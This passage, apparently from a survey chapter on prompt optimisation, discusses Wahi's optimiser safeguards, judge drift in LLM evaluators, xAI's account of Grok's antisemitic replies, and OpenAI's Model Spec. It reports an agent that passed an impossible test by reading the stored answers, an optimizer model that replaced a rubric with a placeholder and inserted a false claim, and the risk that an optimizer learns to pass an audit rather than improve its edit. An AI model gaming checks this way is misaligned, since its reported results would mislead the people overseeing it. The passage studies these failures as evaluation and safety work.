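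The auditor handles questions that no mechanical check can answer, such as whether a new rule would still be correct if somebody replaced every test case. A limit on contract length passes this test if it comes from a professional standard, but not if the optimizer model inferred it from three contracts that happened to exceed it, even if the wording is identical.

Wahi counts 13 interventions by the safeguards in about 50 iterations:

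| Reason for the intervention | Number | Details |
|---|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 | The auditor had approved all six |
| The edit told the agent to use files or commands | 3 | Found by matching known phrases |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 | The optimizer model's own instructions allowed more examples than the check did |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 | Elsewhere the paper says that only a human audit found this |
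| The agent passed an impossible case | 1 | It had read the stored answers |

The count overstates what the new safeguards achieved. The deleted rubric doesn't belong in a list of automatic interventions, and the two rejections for too many examples resulted from a mismatch between two sets of instructions. Nearly half of the interventions came from rerunning the test cases, which any loop with a gate would do. The reruns caught one edit that the auditor had approved but that had lowered a suite's pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent. This is good evidence against relying on a model's reading of an edit, but it does little to show whether the separate roles helped. Wahi leaves the comparison with a control optimiser to a companion paper.

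The evidence that improvements carry over to new cases is also slight. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 frozen ones. Wahi considers this the only result that supports a claim of generalisation, but the frozen gain amounts to two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could move the result by one.

The extra checks at least added few tokens. In that run, the critic, optimizer model and auditor together used about 15,000 tokens, compared with about 45 million for running the test cases.

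Several failures can still get through. Rerunning the cases would not have caught the deleted tax rules, because the cases included the wrong label, which made the edit look like an improvement. The check for file commands detects only the phrases on its list. When the auditor rejects an edit, the optimizer model can revise it up to three times with the earlier objections retained, so it may learn to pass the audit instead of improving the edit. Wahi lists some of the judge's faults as unsolved, such as rating a stray semicolon as worse than an illegal three-year contract term.

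New rules can also fail because older text in the prompt contradicts them. Four cases kept timing out because the prompt told the agent to read a reference file, although it had no access to files. The optimizer model added an instruction further down to skip file reads, which fixed two of the four. All four passed after a rewrite that put the instruction at the top of the section and stated that it overrode everything else. Wahi concludes that the position of a rule can matter about as much as its content, though this rewrite also changed the wording.

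All of this comes from one author, who worked with one family of models and can't release the system. The suites have 9 to 100 cases, and most have fewer than 20. The incidents show that these failures can happen in real use, but not how common each one is.

### Keeping a judge accurate as its inputs change

Wahi's test cases stayed the same while the prompts changed. In a live product the inputs change too, so a judge's verdicts can gradually stop matching people's even if its model and prompt stay the same. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) call this judge drift and propose periodically re-optimising the judge's prompt.

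A simulation tested the idea with data from 600 German and English conversations between shoppers and chatbots, which people had rated from 1 to 5. A judge rated 500 turns in order, and the mix of human ratings changed abruptly after turn 214. The program re-optimised the prompt after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, using the human ratings up to that point.

The table shows how much re-optimising reduced the judge's error compared with leaving the starting prompt unchanged. A negative figure means re-optimising made the judge worse. Each figure is a median over three streams. "Low–First" and "Split" are two of the three patterns of change. In rubric rewriting, a larger model drafts 12 new rubrics and the program keeps the best, or the current one if none is better.

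| Judge and method | Pattern | Before the change (164–214) | Just after it (215–265) | After one update (266–417) | After two updates (418–500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, rubric rewriting | Low–First | 58.0% | −12.1% | 10.8% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, rubric rewriting | Split | 55.2% | −77.7% | −106.4% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, GEPA and worked examples | Low–First | 50.6% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
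| GPT-5.4-nano, GEPA and worked examples | Split | 56.7% | 13.7% | 23.5% | 19.3% |
| Gemma 4, SIMBA | Low–First | 58.7% | 31.3% | 45.8% | 51.0% |
| Gemma 4, SIMBA | Split | 53.4% | 28.9% | 47.2% | 52.4% |

Every method that Kleinkop and colleagues tested under these changes beat the unchanged prompt again by the end, though most had lost part of their earlier advantage. In the Split streams, however, the error of rubric rewriting rose to more than twice that of the unchanged prompt before it recovered, and the first update after the change did not help.

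The choice of validation data may be one reason. At each update, the program wrote new prompts from the latest turns but tested them on the previous batch. For the update at turn 265, the previous batch ended at turn 163, so the program chose a prompt for the new conditions by testing only on the old ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because the other methods used the same batches and coped better. A developer could still avoid the problem by including recent cases in the validation set.

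Updating the prompt when errors rise can work better than updating it on a schedule. In one version, the program re-optimised the prompt whenever the average error over the latest 20 ratings reached 0.4. Over the whole Low–First stream, the error was 0.47 for rubric rewriting, compared with 0.53 under scheduled updates, and 0.49 for GEPA, compared with 0.59. The advantage for GEPA may be smaller, since another table in the paper lists 0.55 for what seems to be the same scheduled run. Responding faster also required more updates.

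The simulation tests the method under favourable conditions, because the program immediately received a human rating for every turn. A shop would have ratings for only a few conversations, and some would be wrong or, often, late. Kleinkop and colleagues say their results do not establish that the system is ready for production.

### The instructions xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour

Prompt wording can also change how a live product behaves when no optimisation loop is involved. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic tropes in public replies on the social network X. CNN's Gold reported in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that xAI apologised and blamed a system update that was active for 16 hours. xAI said in a statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's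 'horrific behavior'*, that the update had accidentally restored "deprecated instructions". The update affected the code around the bot but not the language model.

xAI said that it ran ablations to find the lines responsible. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, reproduces this part of the statement, which blames three instructions. One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". xAI's explanation is that these lines led Grok to put an engaging reply ahead of its core values. In a thread that already contained hateful posts, matching the tone meant adding more of the same.

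xAI did not ask for extremist content in any of the three lines, and a business might reasonably tell a chatbot to match a customer's tone. That instruction caused trouble when it conflicted with xAI's other aims. In Ozer and Nti's coding tasks, too, models broke the specification until they were told in the prompt which requirement took priority.

The explanation is plausible, but it comes from the company responsible, and xAI gave no results from its ablations. It may also be incomplete. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had just added separate instructions to Grok's system prompt, to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them. xAI did not mention this change in its account of the three lines. The fact-checking site PolitiFact attributes Grok's repeated problems to its training material as well as its instructions, and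 the same three lines might have had less effect on a model with different training.

Tests by the *New York Times*, described in The Decoder, give some outside evidence that short edits shifted Grok's answers. They found that by July 11 xAI's updates had moved the answers to the political right on more than half the questions. Most of the changes came from simple edits to the prompt. Answers on social topics such as abortion still leaned left. The tests measured political leaning and did not try the three lines that xAI blamed.

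### Instructions as evidence of intent

Developers can try to state every priority in a prompt, or leave the model to infer what they meant. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, OpenAI says its models should understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret specific instructions. This should let them use good judgement in situations the instructions do not cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that a new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what people want. Under this approach, a prompt's wording is one piece of evidence about its author's intentions, though the Spec still sets out which instructions apply when they conflict.

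OpenAI's Model Spec describes a goal, and OpenAI warns that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

A model that met this goal might keep a customer's phone number out of its replies, even though the shop's rule mentions only names and addresses. Automatic rewriting makes such inferences less reliable, since some sentences in an optimised prompt are there only because they raised a score. In the Web of Lies experiment, the optimiser model added the false claim that every puzzle has a definite answer. A task model inferring the author's intentions would have no obvious way to detect that the author didn't write that claim.
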